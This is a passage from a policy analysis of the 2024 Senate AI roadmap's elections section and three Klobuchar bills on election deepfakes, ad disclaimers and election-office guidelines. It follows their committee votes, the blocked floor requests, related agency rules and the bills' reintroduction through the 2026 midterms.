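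The senators asked Senate committees to act only in the first sentence, and they didn't say whether committees should require watermarks, fund them or just promote them. They directed their request for protections against false content at companies, although Route Fifty's *Proposed federal AI roadmap would fund local election offices* (2024) presented those protections as a priority for lawmakers too. They also didn't say who would decide what was objectively false.

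The section names no election bill and proposes neither a ban on deepfakes nor disclaimers on ads. The group was willing to name bills elsewhere in the roadmap, where it cited six by number. It called for Congress to pass S. 2714, which would authorise a national resource for AI research, and said it was "encouraged by" S. 2138, which would have the government track how automation affects jobs. The roadmap cites S. 4178 and S. 4236, which were introduced after all three of Klobuchar's bills, so hers were not too new to include. The group also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour, so it did not object to bans in general.

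The roadmap does not explain the omission. The most likely reason, though this is only an inference, is that the four senators didn't agree on the election bills. They meant the roadmap to list areas of consensus, and Schumer had already said there was no universal consensus on the ban. Young, one of the group's two Republicans, had called elections a priority in October 2023, but he also thought existing laws could address many fears about AI, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

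Three passages outside the elections section also bear on the bills:

- **Election security grants:** The group wanted emergency AI funding to include money for local election offices, through grants under the Help America Vote Act. The Election Assistance Commission had voted unanimously in February 2024 to let states use these grants against AI-generated disinformation, a change that Klobuchar and Susan Collins had urged.
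- **"Other harmful deepfakes":** The group supported considering legislation on these, and a fake of a candidate could fit the phrase. But the passage is about child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, so it is a weak basis for claiming support for an election law.
- **Likeness rights:** The group asked committees to consider whether people need legal protection against unauthorised use of their name, image or voice. It mentioned creators and victims of fraud, but not candidates. The NO FAKES Act, another bill Klobuchar sponsored, fits this passage better than the deepfake bill because it would protect everyone's voice and likeness.

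### How closely each bill matched

The deepfake bill had the least support in the roadmap. Both address false AI content about elections, but the senators asked companies to act voluntarily, while the bill would let candidates sue anyone who knowingly distributed a fake. The roadmap's standard is whether content is objectively false. The bill's standard is the impression a clip would give a reasonable person, so it could also cover a misleading edit of a real speech. However, the roadmap's wording could include AI-written lies about polling hours, which the bill leaves out.

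The disclaimer bill and the watermarking that the roadmap supports would both help people recognise AI-made material. Software or a camera usually adds a watermark or provenance record that stays with the file, whereas the bill would require whoever pays for an ad to add a notice that voters can see or hear. The group also asked committees to consider best practices for when companies should disclose that their products use AI, but that part of the roadmap is not about campaign ads.

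Of the bills, the guidelines bill most closely matched the forum and the roadmap. It would have the Election Assistance Commission write new advice for election offices. The roadmap had praised the commission's existing toolkit, but it only encouraged states to consider the guidelines they had and did not ask for new ones. The bill also resembles proposals from the forum. Parsons wanted federal agencies, including the commission, to publish best practices for states and localities, and Norden wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to adapt its AI risk guidance for elections. After the forum, Schumer reported "broad consensus" that NIST should help with standards, and the bill gives NIST a consulting role.

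### Schumer's claims about the roadmap

Schumer described a much closer connection. At the markup he said that the roadmap "embraces action to protect elections that mirror the proposals before us today" (the Washington Examiner's *Schumer leads bipartisan charge to devote $32 billion for guidance on AI*). That claim is hard to defend for the deepfake bill, since the roadmap proposes no ban, and it is only loosely true of the disclaimer bill.

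Schumer made a more cautious claim on the Senate floor on 31 July 2024, when he said that some of the roadmap's good ideas "are reflected in these two bills", meaning the deepfake and disclaimer bills (Schumer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The claim is fair if the idea is that voters should be able to tell when AI made something, but the guidelines bill, which he left out, would have been a better example. He also said the roadmap contained "a swath of proposals" to strengthen democracy, which overstated the three sentences and a line about grants that it has on the subject.

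Some press coverage could also easily give readers the impression that the roadmap recommended the election bills. Axios' *Election related AI bills advance out of Senate Rules* (2024) reported that the working group had released its report "and called election-related bills a top priority". Another story from the same day, Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024), attributes the remark to Schumer. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, correctly noted that the roadmap did not endorse any one election bill. In a statement from her office welcoming the roadmap, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that it highlighted priorities she was working on, including elections, but she did not suggest that it endorsed her bills.

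The timing of the bills also counts against the idea that they grew out of Schumer's project. The deepfake bill predated the first forum, and the REAL Political Ads Act was older still, although Schumer thanked Klobuchar on the floor for coming to the forums, hearing what people had to say "and then beginning to take action". The forums could have influenced the two later bills, and in a separate MeriTalk report Klobuchar said that "a lot of ideas" had come out of the meetings. But she traced the disclaimer bill's exclusions for touch-ups to a committee hearing.

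The committee didn't wait for the roadmap either. Axios reported the markup date a week in advance, when the roadmap was still unpublished and Schumer had not explicitly endorsed any AI bill. Klobuchar said she wanted to move "regardless of when the framework comes out", and expected elections to be a major part of it (Axios). But she had discussed the bills extensively with Schumer. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that early in May he named her work as an example of a committee that was almost ready to act. His personal support was clear by the day of the markup, but the bills lacked a joint endorsement that included Rounds and Young, which might have made them harder to dismiss as Democratic bills.

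### Whether the roadmap was too weak

Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the whole plan "pathetic" and said it "leads to a dead end" (Digital Arizona News' *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*). Her criticism was general, but it applies well to the elections section, where the senators asked companies for protections and set no penalty for failing to provide them. Klobuchar had said after the elections forum that the country needed laws and couldn't "just rely on voluntary steps". Eisenstat had also called voluntary safeguards insufficient in her statement.

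Schumer answered that Congress could not solve every problem at once but could "lay down a base of smart, bipartisan policy proposals" (Michigan Public, 2024). He wanted the committees to write the laws, and he didn't want to delay bills that were ready while senators negotiated a single comprehensive one.

That is a reasonable defence of a roadmap without detailed legal text, especially on subjects where committees had barely started, but it is less convincing on elections. The Rules Committee had already written its bills and was voting on them that day, so the group could have endorsed them, as it had endorsed S. 2714, without doing the committee's work.

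## Why committee approval did not become law

On the day of the markup, Axios reported that Schumer planned to move individual AI bills as they gained momentum, rather than one large package. He told reporters that he expected the Senate to pass "a good number of them", though "not all of them", before the end of 2024, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024).

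Under that plan, each bill needed its own Republican votes, Senate floor time and path through the House. Senators also had less room to trade, because they could not accept a rule on political ads in return for, say, research money in the same bill.

Winning Republican votes was the hardest part of passing the bills. Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 Senate seats, so they needed at least nine Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. When Klobuchar argued for the deepfake and disclaimer bills on the floor, she named three Republicans: Hawley, Collins and Murkowski.

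Republicans also controlled the House. Both the deepfake bill and the guidelines bill had bipartisan House versions. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led the first. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the second two days before the markup. But Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* noted that Republicans in Congress, often led by House Speaker Mike Johnson, had strongly opposed the Biden administration's efforts against political disinformation, citing free speech. A ban on deceptive political media would probably have met the same resistance.

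### The committee votes of 15 May 2024

The Rules Committee approved the deepfake and disclaimer bills by 9 votes to 2, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against, and the guidelines bill by 11 to 0, according to Roll Call and other press reports. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) confirms that the committee approved all three bills but gives no vote counts. According to LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB2770*, the committee sent the deepfake bill to the Senate without a written report, so no committee report records that vote.

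The law firm Akin's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) lists a unanimous vote for the deepfake bill and a 9–2 vote for the guidelines bill. It almost certainly has the two votes reversed. Fischer is unlikely to have voted for the deepfake bill, since she spoke against it at the markup and blocked it on the floor 11 weeks later.

The 9–2 count understates the opposition. Under the committee's rules, only senators who are present count in a vote to send a bill to the full Senate, though absent members can record their positions by proxy. Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* (2024) reported that Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz of Texas opposed the two bills by proxy. Even if all eight Republicans had attended and voted no, the nine Democrats would have advanced the bills 9–8.

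McConnell was the most damaging opponent because he was the Republican leader, and Klobuchar had hoped for his support. He argued that the two bills could "tamper" with a "well-developed legal regime" for taking down false ads. But he supported the guidelines bill, also by proxy.

The Republican cosponsors could not offset these votes because none of them sat on the committee. The Senate Rules Committee's *Review of Legislative Activity During the 118th Congress* (2025) does not list Hawley, Collins or Murkowski as members. Klobuchar indirectly acknowledged the problem at the markup when she said the bills had "significant bipartisan support outside of this committee".

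Rounds and Young, the Republicans in Schumer's working group, weren't members either. Young told reporters that day that the group had found areas of agreement on elections but "didn't endorse any specific election bills", and he wanted the committees to work through them. There is no sign that he or Rounds backed any of the three bills, then or later. They were the Republicans who had spent the most time on Schumer's project, so others in their party could reasonably have looked to them for guidance, though their support would not have guaranteed seven more Republican votes.

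### The attempt on the Senate floor

The Senate turned to the bills late on 31 July 2024, after voting 52–39 to move ahead with a nominee for federal judge. Schumer spoke first, according to the Congressional Record (2024). He said more than 40 current and former election officials and national security experts supported the bills, and urged the Senate to pass both "without delay".

Klobuchar then asked for unanimous consent for the Senate to take up the deepfake bill immediately, adopt the committee's amended text and treat the bill as passed, all without debate or a vote. Fischer asked which bill she meant and then objected on free-speech grounds, which ended the request.

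Klobuchar defended the bill for a few minutes and then made the same request for the disclaimer bill. She seemed to expect another refusal. Before making the request, she said she was still hopeful that she and Fischer could "work something out" in the autumn, "at least for this bill". Fischer objected again, and the Senate moved on without voting on either bill.

One objection was enough because Klobuchar was asking every senator to waive the Senate's normal procedure. Fischer's refusal did not defeat the bills, which stayed on the calendar. It meant that Schumer would have to use the slower route:

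- He would move to take up a bill, and senators could debate that motion without limit.
- Sixteen senators would sign a petition to end the debate, and the Senate would vote on it two days later.
- If 60 senators agreed, up to 30 more hours of debate could follow before the Senate voted on whether to take up the bill.
- Opponents could then force the same steps again on the bill itself.

Forcing a vote could easily have taken a week or more for each bill, and each would probably have failed at the first vote that required 60 senators. Schumer did not try, and the official histories of both bills, reproduced by LegiPlex and LegiList, end with their placement on the calendar on 15 May.

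Republican cosponsors Hawley, Collins and Murkowski had just voted on the judge that afternoon, as had Rounds and Young, but none of the five spoke during the exchange.

According to the Congressional Record, Klobuchar made no request to pass the guidelines bill, and it does not seem to have reached the floor later. This is the hardest of the three failures to explain, since nobody on the committee had opposed the bill and McConnell was on record in favour. A senator from outside the committee may have blocked it by privately warning their party leader that they would object, or Klobuchar may have held it back, hoping to pass it with the other two. By then the bill could have done little for the 2024 election, because even if the president had signed it in early August, the Election Assistance Commission would have had until early October to issue its advice.

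The law firm Mintz's analysis, *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), predicted that Congress could agree on reports and non-binding guidelines but that anything more prescriptive faced "long odds". It was right about the prescriptive measures but too optimistic about the guidelines.

### Two bills that passed the Senate that month

The Senate did pass a deepfake bill in July 2024, the DEFIANCE Act, led by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let people sue those who make or spread sexually explicit AI fakes of them without their consent. Schumer told colleagues that it had passed late on Tuesday 23 July, "after most were gone" (Congressional Record, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, 2024).

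The DEFIANCE Act is the closest comparison for the deepfake bill. Both bills dealt with AI fakes of real people and relied mainly on lawsuits by the people depicted. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent, the method Klobuchar tried eight days later, and needed almost no floor time because no senator objected. Fischer's main complaint about the election bills, that they would restrict political speech, did not apply to sexual images, and neither party had to wonder whether the law would hurt its own campaigns.

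The children's online safety package, which combined the Kids Online Safety Act with an update to children's privacy law, took the slower route. Schumer gave it floor time over several days, and it passed 91–3 on 30 July, the day before Klobuchar's requests, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024). He could be confident of winning because the Kids Online Safety Act had 68 cosponsors and the Commerce Committee had approved both parts of the package in each of the previous two years. Schumer said he had worked on the bills with both parties for years and had settled disagreements. Parents whose children had killed themselves after what happened to them on social media had also lobbied senators in person.

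A lack of time explains little by itself. Schumer found days for a bill that was sure to pass, and the DEFIANCE Act took minutes. He could have found time for the election bills if nine Republicans had been ready to support them. He had little reason to spend a week on a likely defeat when the Senate could spend it confirming judges, which took only a simple majority.

Time limited the chance of an agreement. The disclaimer bill was less than five months old in July 2024, and the election was close. Klobuchar's idea of a compromise in the autumn was sensible, but even a quick one would have come after much of the campaign. The election bills also lacked the years of negotiation that the children's package had gone through.

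The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act and the children's package, but the House did not pass either before that Congress ended. On 31 July the Commerce Committee considered S. 4569, the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, posted without the subject's consent. Its lead sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, although Cruz had opposed her election bills two and a half months earlier. The bill also died with that Congress, but the next one passed it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Republicans were plainly willing to work with Klobuchar to regulate deepfakes when the subject was not political campaigns.

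### The last months of 2024 and the federal agencies

In August 2024 Schumer still hoped to add rules on election deepfakes to a bill that Congress had to pass, such as a government funding bill, which would have avoided a separate floor fight. But party leaders in both chambers negotiate such bills, so he would have needed agreement from Johnson and from McConnell, who had voted against the two bills. Congress passed temporary funding bills in September and December and its annual defence bill in December, and none included the election bills.

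All three bills expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The Senate Rules Committee's review labels them "obviated", which usually means "made unnecessary". The review does not define the term, and no other law had made the bills unnecessary, so it seems to mean only that they had lapsed.

Two federal agencies were also considering rules during this period. In July 2024 the FCC proposed a rule, conceived by its Democratic chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, that would have required television and radio stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated material. It resembled the disclaimer bill but would not have covered ads that appeared only online, where many deepfakes spread. Republicans on the FCC opposed it, and the FEC's Republican chair, Sean Cooksey, argued that it intruded on his agency's work. The FCC had not adopted the rule when Rosenworcel left in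 January 2025. Her successor, Brendan Carr, had voted against proposing it.

In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC for a rule stating that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covered deceptive AI content. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the ban applied whatever technology a person used. The interpretation was close to what TechNet had asked the working group to support before the elections forum, and it partly covered the third element of Klobuchar's original plan.

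But the FEC could not widen the law it was interpreting. That law still covered only candidates and their agents, and only when they falsely claimed to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damaged that candidate or party. Neither agency therefore came close to replacing the deepfake bill.

### The bills since 2025

Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2024. McConnell, who had opposed two of the three bills, gave up the party leadership and became chair of the Rules Committee, where he now decided which election bills the committee would consider.

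Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake bill as S. 1213 on 31 March 2025, again with Hawley and Collins. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1213* (2026). The guidelines bill returned as S. 2346 on 17 July 2025 and also stayed in committee, even though McConnell had supported the earlier version. The Senate Rules Committee's *Legislation* page, which lists bills by the date of their latest action, showed no action on either bill between late June and early November 2026.

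The disclaimer bill reappeared in the House in July 2026, an election year. Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles federal elections, introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026) on 23 July with four other Democrats and no Republicans. The official description of its purpose matches that of Klobuchar's 2024 bill.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Ads Act in the Senate on 27 July 2026, and Ro Khanna, also a California Democrat, followed in the House three days later. The bill would widen the law that the FEC had interpreted in 2024 rather than create a separate ban on deepfakes. According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, the law would apply to AI content and to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate or political committee, and the false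 claim would no longer have to be damaging. The office describes these changes as bipartisan recommendations from the FEC's members.

That origin might make the AI Ads Act easier for Republicans to accept than the deepfake bill, but also leave gaps. The idea of falsely speaking for someone fits a cloned voice imitating the candidate, as in the Biden robocall, better than it fits the Trump-Fauci images, in which nobody claimed to speak for Trump. The office listed endorsements from Public Citizen, Common Cause and three other advocacy groups, but no Republican sponsors. The Rules Committee listed no action on the bill after its introduction.

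Campaigns meanwhile used AI much more widely in 2026 than in 2024. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) describes several examples from federal races:

- An ad in Kentucky used AI video to show Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands and checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. Its makers called it satire, so the deepfake bill might have exempted it, but the disclaimer bill would have required a notice.
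- Another ad in the same race showed Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a wartime foxhole, with no apparent disclosure.
- The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, made deepfakes of Schumer and of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reciting comments they had made in writing.

The last example would be hard to judge under the deepfake bill because it paired real words with fake footage. A viewer who believed Talarico had said them on camera would be wrong about what he did, so the video would probably meet the bill's definition of deceptive. Schumer might not have been able to sue, because he was not up for election in 2026.

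These ads also make a compromise harder. Axios found that Republicans had made most of the AI campaign material, although some Democrats used it too. WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, an opinion piece critical of Schiff's bill, credited such ads with boosting two Republican challengers in California. In 2024 Fischer could object to the bills on principle without giving up much, but by 2026 a ban would have restricted a practice of her party's own Senate campaign committee.

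Congress passed none of these bills before the November 2026 midterms. By then about 30 states had laws on deceptive AI in elections, by Public Citizen's count. Morelle had told Axios in May that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority for him if Democrats won back the House. The Democrats' midterm victory should give him that opportunity in January 2027, when McConnell is also due to retire from the Senate. The current bills will expire that month, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new bills will still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump's signature.
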